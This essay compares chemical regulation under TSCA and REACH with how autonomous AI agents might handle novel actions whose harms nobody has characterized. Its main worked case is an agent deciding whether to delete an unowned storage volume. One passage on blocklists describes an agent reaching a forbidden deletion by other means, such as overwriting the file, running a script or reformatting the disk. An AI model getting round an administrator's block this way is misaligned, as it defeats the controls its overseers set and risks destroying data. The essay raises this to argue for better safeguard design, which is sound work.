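# Novel Chemicals and Novel Actions: How Autonomous Agents Should Treat Harms Nobody Has Characterized

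## Unknown harms in substances and in actions

Chemical regulation governs which substances companies may make and sell, and on what terms. Much of this law deals with uncharacterized harm, meaning harm whose nature, size or probability nobody has yet measured or reliably estimated, and which may turn out to be nil. Autonomous AI agents are programs that pursue a goal on a computer without a person approving every step. They face a similar difficulty with novel actions, for which neither the agent nor its overseers have a close precedent with a known outcome. Legislators have worked on the chemical problem for half a century, but the agent problem is much newer, and most proposed answers to it come from computer science rather than law.

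### Hazard, exposure and risk

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk, which people often confuse in everyday speech. Hazard is the harm a thing can do, exposure is how much of it reaches someone, and risk combines the two. SETAC, the Society of Environmental Toxicology and Chemistry, uses a fish as an example. Laboratory tests measure the hazard, for example by finding how much of a chemical the fish can take before it produces fewer offspring. The exposure is the amount of the chemical in the water where the fish lives. The risk is the probable fall in the number of offspring. A strong poison in a sealed drum can therefore carry less risk than a mild irritant in a town's drinking water.

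Official definitions of risk differ slightly. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes it in *About Risk Assessment* as the chance of harmful effects from exposure to something in the environment. The glossary in the European Commission's *The Second Report on Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures* includes severity as well as probability. The European definition is more useful here because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a rash is not the same risk as a one-in-a-thousand chance of liver failure.

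Assessors estimate a substance's risk in four steps, which the EPA's *Human Health Risk Assessment* sets out. They examine whether the substance can cause harm, and in what circumstances (hazard identification); how the effect changes with the dose (dose-response assessment); and how often, when and at what levels people come into contact with it (exposure assessment). They then combine the results (risk characterization). The scheme goes back to a 1983 National Research Council report known as the Red Book, according to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on what AI policy could learn from environmental health. If nobody has done the first step, assessors have no effect to plot against dose, and even a perfect exposure figure shows only how much of an uncharacterized substance people are taking in.

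### Three states of knowledge

A harm can be unknown to different degrees. Andy Stirling's *Keep it complex* (2010) traces the strict distinction between risk and uncertainty to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated uncertainty that people can measure, which he called risk, from uncertainty that they cannot. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), which collects case studies of hazards that governments mostly acted on late, adds ignorance, where nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. Since "risk" already has a technical meaning, plain descriptions are safer: a known harm, a known kind of harm with unknown probability, and a harm nobody has looked for.

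In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee dates an example of each:

- **Known harm:** asbestos dust, from 1930.
- **Known kind of harm, unknown probability:** antibiotics in animal feed, from 1965. Scientists thought it plausible that the practice would breed resistance in people too, but could not say how probable that was. The EU banned antibiotics as growth promoters in 1999.
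- **Harm nobody has looked for:** CFCs, the chlorine compounds once common in aerosols, before 1974. They were fairly inert, and less hazardous by the usual measures than the substances they replaced. Until scientists proposed a mechanism in 1974, nobody had considered that they might destroy ozone in the stratosphere.

Asbestos appears in Gee's table a second time, under ignorance, because before 1959 nobody expected it to cause mesothelioma, a type of cancer. So one substance can be in two states at once, with one of its harms well understood and another unknown.

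The difference matters even for the simplest decision rule, which is to go ahead when *p* × *H* < *B*. Here *p* is the probability of harm, *H* is its size, and *B* is the benefit of going ahead. When only the kind of harm is known, *p* is missing. When nobody has looked for harms, *H* is missing too, and nobody knows which test to run to find it.

Chemists can know some of a substance's properties before anyone knows its harms. For example, they knew early on that CFCs, PCBs and MTBE were new, long-lived and quick to spread. *Twelve late lessons* argues that regulators could have deduced from this that any problem that developed would take many years to go away, even without knowing what the problem would be.

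### Agents, tools and an unrecorded volume

Most current autonomous agents are large language models running in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the situation, then writes a next step. Surrounding software carries out that step through a tool, such as a command line, payment service, email account or database, and returns the result to the model. The loop repeats until the agent reports success, gives up or reaches a limit. The model's text changes nothing outside the loop until a tool acts on it, so developers can install a check before the tool, called an action gate, that can allow, limit, delay or refuse the step.

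Actions differ in reversibility, which is how fully someone can restore the earlier state and how much time, money or effort that takes. Listing files changes almost nothing. But a recipient may not return a payment, nobody can unsend a message that someone has read, and a deletion is permanent if no backup exists. Even undoing an action may not undo its consequences. An agent that disconnects a shop's database can reconnect it in seconds, but the shop will still have lost any orders it missed in the meantime.

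A side effect is a change an agent makes to the world that its task did not call for. Instructions seldom list everything an agent should leave alone, so the agent may have no explicit reason to avoid side effects. Impact regularization, one line of research on the problem, reduces the agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world.

Suppose a company tells an agent to free disk space on its servers. The agent finds a large storage volume (a block of disk that the system treats as a single drive) with no recorded owner, no label and no entry in the inventory. It might hold scratch files from a project that ended years ago, or the only copy of the payroll history. The agent has five options.

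| Option | If nobody needs the volume | If somebody does | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Frees the space at once | Destroys the data | Only through a backup |
| Move it to an archive | Frees the space, at some storage cost | Programs that expect the data in its old place fail | Copy it back |
| Detach it for a week | Frees nothing yet | The same programs fail, and someone may complain | Reattach it |
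| Ask | Costs time and someone's attention | The owner may come forward | Nothing to undo |
| Do nothing | The disk keeps filling | The data stays safe for now | Nothing to undo, unless the full disk causes failures |

In the toxicologist's terms, the hazard of deletion is what it could destroy, and the exposure is how many people and programs depend on the data. The agent knows neither, but it does know to expect the loss of something that somebody needs, which puts the case mostly in the middle state of knowledge. It may know even less about some of the possible harm. For example, the volume could hold the keys that unlock every other backup, and perhaps nobody would think to check.

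*Twelve late lessons* also distinguishes institutional ignorance, where the information exists but hasn't reached the people making the decision, from societal ignorance, where nobody has it. Better communication can fix institutional ignorance, while societal ignorance calls for research and for choices that leave room to adapt. Ignorance about the volume may be institutional, because a colleague may know exactly what it is, whereas ignorance about a newly synthesized molecule is often societal.

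### Two errors and a default

A regulator or an agent can err by permitting something harmful or by refusing something harmless. An agent deciding whether to delete the volume could erase the payroll history, or it could keep scratch files until the disk fills and programs crash.

Statisticians call these two errors false negatives, which miss a real effect, and false positives, which report one that is not there. By convention, scientists accept a finding only if chance would produce it less than one time in 20, or one in 100. This limits false positives, but it also means scientists can miss real effects when samples are small or the data noisy. *Twelve late lessons* calls this bias unsound as public policy when the missed effect is a disaster.

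CFCs are a false negative on a global scale, but confirmed false positives are harder to find. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, count a case as a false positive only if authorities acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the activity did not pose it. They accepted four of 88 alleged cases: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. The swine flu measures led to some deaths, so refusing or overreacting is not automatically the safe mistake. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria in the original publication of this count were questionable and labelled highly uncertain risks as real. The evidence was also unsettled in about a third of the 88 cases, so the true number of false alarms could be a good deal higher than the four confirmed.

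People can mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety, as British officials did with BSE, or mad cow disease, which scientists first identified in cattle in 1986. The agriculture ministry's early position relied on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves. *Twelve late lessons* recounts that the government kept citing an absence of evidence while nobody was looking for any. Research to test the belief began only in 1989, and eventually showed that cows did pass the disease to their calves.

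The value of an empty search depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose the company's inventory lists 99 percent of the volumes in use and half of the abandoned ones. A missing entry is then 50 times as likely for an abandoned volume as for one in use (0.5 against 0.01), so it is strong evidence that nobody needs the volume. But if staff stopped updating the inventory years ago, a recent volume will have no entry whether or not anyone uses it, so the missing entry isn't evidence either way.

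The company still wants to make its chemical and the disk is still filling, so someone has to decide what to do. Without evidence, the decision depends on a default. Under default-allow, everything goes ahead unless someone shows it to be harmful, so uncharacterized harms get through. Default-deny blocks everything until it meets a stated condition, which keeps out harmless things too. Postponing the decision also applies one of these defaults, because in the meantime the chemical is either on the market or off it. Lawyers handle the same problem with the burden of proof, which determines which side must produce evidence and therefore which side loses when there is none.

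Default assumptions also affect calculations that look like pure measurement. Animal tests use high doses, but people mostly encounter low ones. As *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* explains, an assessor must assume that harm shrinks in proportion to the dose all the way to zero, that it vanishes below some threshold, or something in between. The resulting estimates can differ by orders of magnitude.

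### Chemical law as a model for AI

President Gerald Ford signed the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) on October 11, 1976. Chemicals already in commerce were listed in an inventory and could stay on the market without EPA review (LIMSWiki, *Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*), while new ones came under separate rules. In 2006 the European Union adopted REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which requires companies to register chemicals and supply data on them before selling them. Congress heavily amended TSCA in 2016, for both new and existing chemicals, but did not try to copy the European law (Uyesato and Bergkamp, *Reformed TSCA and REACH*). Engler (2026), in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, told a Senate committee on behalf of an industry coalition that ambiguous terms in TSCA, including those on how certain the EPA must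 be, had caused significant problems in reviews of new chemicals.

Several writers have compared AI to chemicals, often because of harms that surface late. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain likened it to asbestos at a 2019 medical conference, in remarks that appear in the Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (2019). He said that it turns up everywhere though nobody explicitly installed it, and that people may regret its latent effects once it is too hard to remove. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, uses the comparison of lead in food, where no single meal contains a noticeable amount but the damage to mental health builds slowly. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI to PFAS, a family of persistent synthetic chemicals. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont linked low doses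 of these chemicals to enlarged livers in rats, and the company suppressed the evidence.

Others have drawn on chemical law for ideas about regulating AI. Leigh Dodds's February 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, is a thought experiment based on REACH and its slogan "no data, no market". Companies would register uses of AI such as facial recognition and autonomous vehicles, submit standard test documentation, and share data and costs, as chemical firms do to avoid repeating animal tests. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites REACH among the precedents for a national register of the most capable AI models. Developers would have to register a model before deploying it publicly, but would not need a license.

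Two works draw on rules for chemicals that are not yet on the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the American rules for test marketing a new chemical. The manufacturer must show the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and must declare the maximum quantity, the maximum number of people who will receive the substance, and the maximum number who may be exposed to it. The paper uses these caps as a model for limiting who may use an advanced AI system inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) draws on the distinction in REACH between scientific research, normally in quantities below one tonne a year, and research aimed at developing a product. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* stresses that review before sale makes drug manufacturers prove safety, where otherwise the public or enforcement agencies would have to find the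 harm.

These comparisons liken an AI system or an algorithm to a chemical, but a single action can be compared to one too. Deleting the unrecorded volume is like making the first commercial batch of a new compound, because the decision has to come before anyone has data on the effects.

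## Who has to prove what when nothing is known

When a company wants to sell an untested compound and an agency wants to stop it, both may know equally little about the compound, and the burden of proof then decides the outcome. Lawyers divide this burden into the burden of production, which is the duty to supply evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which falls on whoever loses if that evidence leaves the question open. The original TSCA, the amended TSCA and REACH assign these burdens differently, and untested substances have fared very differently under them.

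### The 1976 Act

The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which proposed an American law on toxic substances in 1971, wanted the government to act before damage occurred. *Three Years After* (McLean, 2020) quotes the council's objection to allowing "the entire population or the entire environment to be used as a laboratory". The law Congress passed five years later was milder. A company had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but could start after 90 days if the agency had not objected, even if it had failed to object only because it was slow or short of staff. The notice did not have to contain any new safety data (Marrapese, Watson and Amick, 2026, *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished*), though the EPA could demand tests as a condition of approval.

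The rules were looser still for chemicals already in use. About 62,000 were in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and they stayed on the market. The agency could order tests on them only by writing a regulation, and usually only after finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk. Marrapese and colleagues point out that this finding often required the information the agency was trying to get. Companies had a reason not to run their own tests, because the results might give the EPA the missing evidence. For chemicals with large production and wide exposure, the Act let the agency order tests without the finding on risk, but the agency still had to write a regulation.

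This led to few tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. At that pace, testing them all would take more than 8,000 years. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013), a testing rule took three to five years to finish, and companies then needed another two to two and a half years to do the tests. The EPA also asked companies to provide data voluntarily. They agreed to do so for most of the chemicals made or imported in the largest amounts, but no company volunteered data for more than 200 of these. About 700 new chemicals a year were also entering commerce, and the GAO found in 2009 that companies generally did not test those for toxicity unless required to.

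Restricting a chemical was harder than testing it. By 1994 the EPA had reviewed the risks of about 2 percent of the 62,000 chemicals, and the GAO counted regulations on five of them. Marrapese and colleagues, who count more strictly, find that only the rule on PCBs was a final and enforceable rule on an existing chemical in the Act's first 40 years. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, blames the burden of proof. The phrase "unreasonable risk" occurs more than 35 times in the original Act, and each time the EPA had to prove the risk.

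### The asbestos ruling

Asbestos should have been an easy case, since its harms were about as well characterized as those of any substance. The EPA started work on a rule in 1979 and issued a phased ban on most products containing asbestos in 1989. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down almost all of the ban. According to McLean's account of the ruling, the judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but objected to how the EPA had justified a ban in particular.

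TSCA at that time required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The EPA had compared a world with no further regulation to a world with no asbestos, and the court wanted it to estimate the costs of intermediate options, such as warning labels and limits on particular uses. The court also wanted the agency to weigh evidence on substitutes, some of which were also carcinogens, and on whether cars with asbestos-free brakes would crash more often. The judges were also troubled by the cost of the ban, which they put at $200 million to $300 million for one part that would save about seven lives over 13 years, and at $74 million per life in the most expensive case.

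The EPA had to show that asbestos was harmful, that each milder measure would fall short, and that the replacements would not be worse. Each possible alternative added to what the agency had to prove, while the manufacturers' products stayed on sale by default.

The court upheld one part of the ban that bears directly on novel actions. It let the EPA forbid asbestos products that companies no longer made, along with any future uses that nobody had yet invented, even though the judges accepted that nobody could calculate the costs and benefits of unknown products. They had demanded detailed figures for brake linings, whose makers and customers stood to lose something, whereas a ban on products that did not exist did not yet take anything away from anyone.

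After the ruling, McLean writes, the EPA issued no further rule restricting an existing chemical until 2019 and focused instead on new chemicals and new uses. Rothschild (2024) notes that TSCA was long considered a law with little practical effect.

### A finding for each new chemical

Since the 2016 amendments, the EPA must reach a decision on every new chemical before a company can make it, so a company can no longer go ahead just because the agency hasn't responded. The Fifth Circuit (2024) lists three possible findings: the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, the information is insufficient to evaluate it, or it is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. Under the second finding, a lack of data counts against the company. Marrapese and colleagues say that missing information is now enough reason for the EPA to regulate a new chemical's manufacture and use.

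The change was smaller for chemicals already on the market, which still stay on sale until the EPA has built a case against them. Congress dropped the "least burdensome" test and told the EPA to judge risk without regard to cost. The agency still considers cost when choosing among measures that would remove the risk and when granting exemptions for critical uses. It must keep at least 20 existing chemicals under evaluation at any time and take each from selection to final rule within seven years. It completed rules on ten in the first decade after the change, more than in the previous four decades.

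The EPA can now order tests without first writing a regulation, which makes data easier to get, but it must still produce evidence to justify asking for the data it lacks. It ordered seven companies to study the long-term effects of 1,1,2-trichloroethane, and in 2024 a federal appeals court threw those orders out. E&E News' *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders* calls the decision the first judicial reading of the Act's standard for demanding data. The EPA had relied partly on material it had not published, and the D.C. Circuit (2024) refused to count that toward the "substantial evidence" the law requires.

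### East Fork

In *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, decided on September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit rejected the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. The same court had rejected the asbestos ban. The rule banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, including an average limit of 2 parts per million over an eight-hour day. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, sets the limit at 25.

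The court found that "errors of law occurred and substantial evidence did not support EPA's decision" (quoted in the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*, 2026). It cancelled both the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk on which the rule was based. The judges also ruled against the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had wanted stricter regulation (Jones, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, 2026).

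Jones reports that the court found two main faults. First, the EPA had made a single finding for the chemical as a whole, but the court read the Act as requiring a finding for each use. This matters because the agency's own 2020 evaluation had found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 uses and none in the other six. Second, the EPA had assumed that workers wear no protective equipment. The court found too little evidence for that assumption and thought it conflicted with past practice and OSHA standards.

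The second fault matters well beyond one solvent. When nobody has measured how often workers wear respirators, an assessor has to make an assumption, and the cautious one is that they don't. After *East Fork*, that assumption needs its own evidence, at least in the Fifth Circuit. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) adds that the EPA cannot play down information in its records without a robust justification, and that the Act's standard of evidence is stricter than the one courts apply to most agency decisions. Bergeson's firm advises companies on TSCA, so its memos come from one side of these disputes. The EPA had itself proposed in September 2025 to go back to judging each use separately and to take workplace controls into account.

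Courts can also fault the EPA for regulating too little. Beveridge & Diamond's mid-2026 *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that the Ninth Circuit sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated. It also lists the EPA's new rule on chrysotile asbestos, the type still in commercial use, as awaiting a decision in the Fifth Circuit.

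### No data, no market

Unlike TSCA, European law generally makes companies provide the health data on the chemicals they produce, according to GAO's 2009 testimony *Chemical Regulation*. Article 5 of REACH, titled "No data, no market", forbids companies to make a substance in the EU or put it on the market there unless they have registered it where the regulation requires this. The requirement generally starts at one tonne a year for each manufacturer or importer, and companies must submit more data as the tonnage rises.

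REACH also required companies to register old substances in stages, with the last deadline in 2018, instead of exempting them permanently. This is probably its largest departure from the American law, because old substances were by far the most numerous.

The European Chemicals Agency checks that a registration file is complete, and the company may then go ahead without waiting for anyone to judge the substance safe. If the authorities later want to restrict it, they generally have to show an unacceptable risk. For most substances, then, REACH moves the burden of production to the company but leaves much of the burden of persuasion with the state. For substances of very high concern, a separate procedure makes the applicant justify continued use.

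| Law | New substance, no data | Old substance, no data | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA, 1976 | May go ahead after 90 days | Stays on sale | Both kinds are sold |
| TSCA, since 2016 | EPA can restrict it because the data are missing | Stays on sale until the EPA proves unreasonable risk | The new one waits and the old one is sold |
| REACH | No sale at or above one tonne a year | The same, after deadlines that ended in 2018 | Registered substances are sold |

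### The price of a mistake and the value of a check

An example shows why the starting point matters so much. Suppose the benefit *B* is 100 and the possible loss *H* is 100,000. Under the simple rule from the previous section, acting is worth *B* − *pH* on average, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is less than *B*/*H*, or one in a thousand.

A probability that small is hard to establish from experience. If trials are independent, it takes about 3,000 harmless ones to be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 0.001, and a novel action has had no trials.

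Judged by this threshold, an ordinary legal standard of proof can be far too strict. Marrapese and colleagues describe a draft bill, released in the House of Representatives in January 2026, that would require the EPA to find an unreasonable risk "more likely than not" to occur. If judges took that to mean that the harm itself must be more likely than not, the agency could step in only when *p* exceeded 0.5, which is 500 times the threshold in this example. Judges could instead require only that the EPA be more confident than not that a risk is unreasonable, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster could then qualify.

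Now suppose that someone can run a check, at a cost *c*, that always reveals the harm if it is there. They act only if the result is clean, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, so the plan is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *c* on average. This beats acting at once when *c* is less than *p*(*H* − *B*), and it beats doing nothing when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*. The check is therefore worth at most the smaller of these two limits.

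| Probability of harm, *p* | Best choice without a check | Most that a perfect check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Act | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | Act | 9.99 |
| 0.001 | Acting and refraining are equal | 99.90 |
| 0.01 | Refrain | 99.00 |
| 0.1 | Refrain | 90.00 |
| 0.5 | Refrain | 50.00 |

The check is worth most at the threshold, where the choice between acting and refraining is closest. It is never worth more than the benefit of acting, even though the possible loss is a thousand times larger, because anyone can avoid the loss by refraining. The most useful result for uncharacterized harms is that an agent can decide to run a low-cost check without a precise estimate of *p*. If the check costs 10, it is the best choice for any *p* between about 0.0001 and 0.9.

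Real checks miss some harms, and even a fairly low miss rate can make a check useless. Suppose *p* = 0.01 and a check catches 90 percent of harms and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability of harm to about 0.00101, which is still just above the threshold. The right choice is to refrain whatever the result, so the check is worth nothing. If it catches 95 percent, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.0005, acting becomes worthwhile, and the check is worth up to 49.

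When no practical check exists, or nobody knows what to check for, the default decides whether the action goes ahead. Allowing it by default amounts to betting that *p* is below the threshold, and denying it by default amounts to betting that *p* is above. If the size of the harm is also unknown, so is the threshold, which would be 0.1 for a loss of 1,000 and 0.00001 for a loss of 10 million. By exempting 62,000 chemicals, TSCA bet that *p* was below the threshold for each of them. Many of those bets were surely safe, since most of the chemicals had been in use for years without any obvious disaster, but that record is weaker evidence about harms that take decades to appear.

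### Keeping the choice open

The calculation so far assumes that the decision is made only once. Often the decision can wait, and an irreversible action then gives up the chance to use what is learned later. The simple average leaves out this loss. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers whether to develop a natural area. Owners who preserve the area this year can still develop it next year, when they may know more about its value, but they can't undo development. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

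Suppose that deleting the unrecorded storage volume from the previous section brings a benefit of 100, but that there is a 0.0005 probability that somebody needs it, in which case the loss is 100,000. Deletion passes the simple test, because it is worth 100 − 50 = 50 on average. But suppose also that waiting a week causes a loss of 10, and that anyone who needs the data is certain to come forward in that time. Waiting is then worth (0.9995 × 100) − 10 = 89.95, which is much better than deleting immediately, even though immediate deletion passes the test.

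The gain from learning during that week is 49.95, which equals *p*(*H* − *B*). Waiting is a kind of check, and like other checks it helps only if something can turn up. If the agent waits a week and tells nobody, the owner has no reason to come forward, and the company loses 10 from the delay and learns nothing. British officials waited in much the same way over BSE while nobody was running the experiments.

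An agent can act on far weaker evidence when its action is reversible. If it detaches the volume instead of deleting it, the worst result may be an outage that costs 500 before someone reattaches the disk, which raises the threshold from 0.001 to 0.2. Detaching the volume also helps test whether the data is needed, since a program that fails is a sign that somebody needs it.

Waiting can also destroy options. A disk may fill up and corrupt a database in the meantime, or a patient may die before a drug reaches the market. When acting and waiting would each cause a permanent loss, the irreversibility effect no longer automatically favors waiting, and the decision-maker has to compare the two losses.

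### The precautionary principle and its critics

Many environmental laws and treaties express this kind of caution as a precautionary principle. Under its weak form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off protective measures. Few people object to that, but it leaves open who must prove what. The strong form assigns the burden of proof. Sachs defines it as the claims that regulation should presumptively apply to an activity or product that poses serious threats, even if scientists do not fully understand those threats, and that whoever wants to go ahead must overcome that presumption.

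The best-known critic is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong principle gives no direction. In a passage that Sachs quotes, he calls it paralyzing, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because every option carries some serious risk. For example, leaving asbestos in brakes could give people cancer, removing it could cause crashes, and some of the substitutes were carcinogens. A rule against creating serious risks would forbid all of these options, including doing nothing. On this view, people who think the principle favors one option are considering only one of the risks. Other critics, including John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, have made a related complaint about measures that reduce one risk but increase another.

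Sachs replies that this misdescribes how the principle works in practice. American law already uses strong precaution in many licensing schemes, including the review of new drugs, and it has not paralyzed the Food and Drug Administration. The law can also set a burden that companies are able to meet. It might require a company to show that its product's benefits outweigh the costs, which keeps trade-offs in the analysis and changes only who does it. Sachs also argues that the burden makes companies investigate their products before harm occurs, and that those who impose risks on others have a moral duty to justify them. He does not want the principle applied everywhere, but thinks it suits cases where the gravity or frequency of the harm is deeply uncertain, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis then has little information to use.

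This seems a good but partial answer. Sunstein's objection is very strong against an instruction to avoid serious risks, because there may be no way to obey it. The objection is weaker against a rule about evidence, which sets a default and says when to depart from it. An agent told never to risk serious harm might find every option for the storage volume forbidden, including letting the disk fill. If it were instead told to leave the volume alone until someone confirms that nobody needs it, it could follow the instruction, though the disk might still fill in the meantime.

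The reply does not remove the losses that the default causes. When a useful drug or a harmless chemical waits for evidence, the people it would have helped lose out, and they are hard to identify because they never received it. The default can also protect worse products if it applies only to new ones. Under TSCA since 2016, a safer substitute may sit in review while the untested chemical it would replace remains on sale. This is a reason to set deadlines for old products too, as REACH did.

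### Allowlists and blocklists

Computer security engineers face the same choice whenever they decide what a program may do. They can forbid listed operations and permit the rest (a blocklist, or default-allow), or permit listed operations and forbid the rest (an allowlist, or default-deny).

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued for allowlists in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a paper that still shapes how engineers design secure systems. They called the principle fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They reasoned that mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice. Users soon complain if a legitimate operation is missing from an allowlist, but when a dangerous operation is missing from a blocklist, everything appears to work normally and the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

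An agent can get around a blocklist because there are many ways to do the same thing. If an administrator forbids the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still erase a file by overwriting it with an empty one, running a short script or reformatting the disk. It may do so without any bad intention, trying another method after the first one fails, as a programmer would. A blocklist can contain only the dangers that somebody has already thought of, so it offers the least protection against harms that nobody has looked for.

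Allowlists have weak points too, because an entry may permit much more than it seems to. Permission to run Python, a general programming language, is permission to do nearly anything the computer can do. The same program may both read a file and overwrite it, so a useful allowlist has to specify the operation and the target as well as the tool. *East Fork* was decided on a similar question, whether a judgment about a whole chemical can stand in for judgments about its uses.

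How entries get onto an allowlist matters just as much. Some security products build their first allowlist by approving whatever already runs on a machine. This avoids many complaints on the first day, but it also approves any malicious program already present. The TSCA inventory began similarly. It works as an allowlist, since a chemical that is not on it counts as new and needs review, but its first 62,000 entries were listed because they were in commerce at the time.

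Saltzer and Schroeder's argument also depends on refusal being safe. Refusing access to confidential files usually is. But building engineers often design electrically locked exit doors to unlock when the power fails, because trapping people in a fire is worse than letting a thief in. Doing nothing may likewise be the wrong choice for an agent that manages a hospital's power supply or a nearly full disk, so its designers have to decide what it should do when it lacks permission for everything useful.

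## How a new chemical is reviewed before it may be made

Under TSCA, a company that wants to make a new chemical needs permission from the EPA, which it requests by filing a premanufacture notice. The EPA usually attaches restrictions rather than approving or refusing outright. In recent years it has done so for about nine in ten of the new chemicals it has decided on.

### From notice to finding

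The notice identifies the substance and describes its intended uses, expected production volume, the workers who will handle it, likely releases and waste disposal. The company must also submit any relevant test data it has. Engler says that rules from December 2024 require fuller notices than before. He took part in thousands of these reviews as an EPA chemist before joining a law firm that advises industry. At the EPA, he checked each chemical's identity and properties so that other assessors could estimate hazard and exposure. Staff then met to make a decision.

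The agency has 90 days for this review. The U.S. Code lets it order new tests if it needs them to review the notice. The public can also comment, but the invitation may come after the 90 days have passed. EPA's *Certain New Chemicals; Receipt and Status Information for November 2025, December 2025* (2026), which also covers January, came out on June 5, 2026, more than 90 days after the latest submission it covers.

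In a consent order for one substance (EPA, 2016), assessors estimated that a worker might get up to 1,764 milligrams of it on the skin in a day, and that inhalation would be negligible. They expected customers to release it into water on one day a year, at a concentration of 89 parts per billion, which was above the agency's level of concern for aquatic life. Yet the EPA concluded that it could not determine the potential for adverse effects, because it did not have enough information about the hazard. Assessors often fill that gap with predictions from similar chemicals.

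The EPA's review ends in one of five findings, three of which lead to the same type of order. The company has to wait for a finding even if the EPA misses its deadline.

| Finding | What the EPA must do | When the company may start |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Ban or limit it | Only within the limits, if at all |
| The information is insufficient to evaluate it | Issue an order that restricts it | When the order allows |
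| It may present an unreasonable risk | Issue an order that restricts it | When the order allows |
| Production and exposure will be substantial | Issue an order, often with tests | When the order allows |
| It is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Publish the finding | At once |

The finding on production and exposure is the most unusual because the EPA can make it without any sign that the chemical is toxic. The EPA can ask for data just because a company plans to make a large amount of a substance and many people will be exposed to it. The same reasoning applies to an agent's novel action. An unfamiliar command that affects one test file may need no review, but the same command sent to every customer account does, even if nobody can say what would go wrong.

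### Permission with conditions

Most restrictions on new chemicals come in a consent order, an agreement that lets the company make the chemical within set limits, often before it has completed the required tests. Under the EPA's template (2024), which has blanks for the details, the company must submit certain toxicity tests before its total production passes a stated number of kilograms. It must also protect workers' skin and give them respirators, or else keep the concentration in workplace air below a stated limit. Another EPA template, *TSCA Section 5 Order for a New Chemical Substance*, includes reports on cumulative volume so that the agency can tell when production is approaching the level at which tests are required.

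Toxicity studies are expensive, and a company may not want to pay for them before it knows whether anyone will buy the product. The production limit in the order lets it sell a small amount first, and if the product fails commercially, nobody has to run the tests. Meanwhile, the limit restricts how much of an uncharacterized substance reaches people. A consent order binds only the company that signs it, so the EPA usually follows it with a significant new use rule that extends similar limits to everyone else.

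Engler says that some companies accept very restrictive terms just to reach the market, while others spend months negotiating. Customers who buy a restricted chemical then have to keep their own records, and they can be fined nearly $50,000 a day for missing records even if nobody was harmed. He says many customers therefore buy an older product that doesn't carry these duties.

The EPA sometimes reconsiders an order it has already issued. In September 2024 it asked a federal court to send back an order covering 18 premanufacture notices from Chevron, for substances connected with waste plastics. The agency admitted that it "has doubts about the correctness of its decision", according to Bergeson & Campbell.

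### Exemptions

Some chemicals skip the full review because a limit on their use, or something about the substance itself, should keep the risk low.

| Exemption | What should keep the risk low | Review by the EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Small quantities, with technically qualified supervision | None beforehand |
| Polymers | Large molecules that meet set criteria and tend not to enter cells | None beforehand |
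| Low volume | No more than 10,000 kilograms a year | 30 days |
| Low release and exposure | Strict limits on contact with people and the environment | 30 days |
| Test marketing | Caps on quantity, customers and exposure | An application before the trial |

The exemptions for low volume and for low release have a stricter test than the full review. The EPA may grant them only if the chemical "will not present" an unreasonable risk, while an ordinary notice needs a finding that such a risk is "not likely". But the agency has a third of the time to decide. In a 2022 petition, the environmental law organization Earthjustice said that about 600 PFAS, half of all those in commerce, had entered through these two exemptions. It called this use of the exemptions illegal and asked the EPA to revoke the approvals (Common Dreams, 2022).

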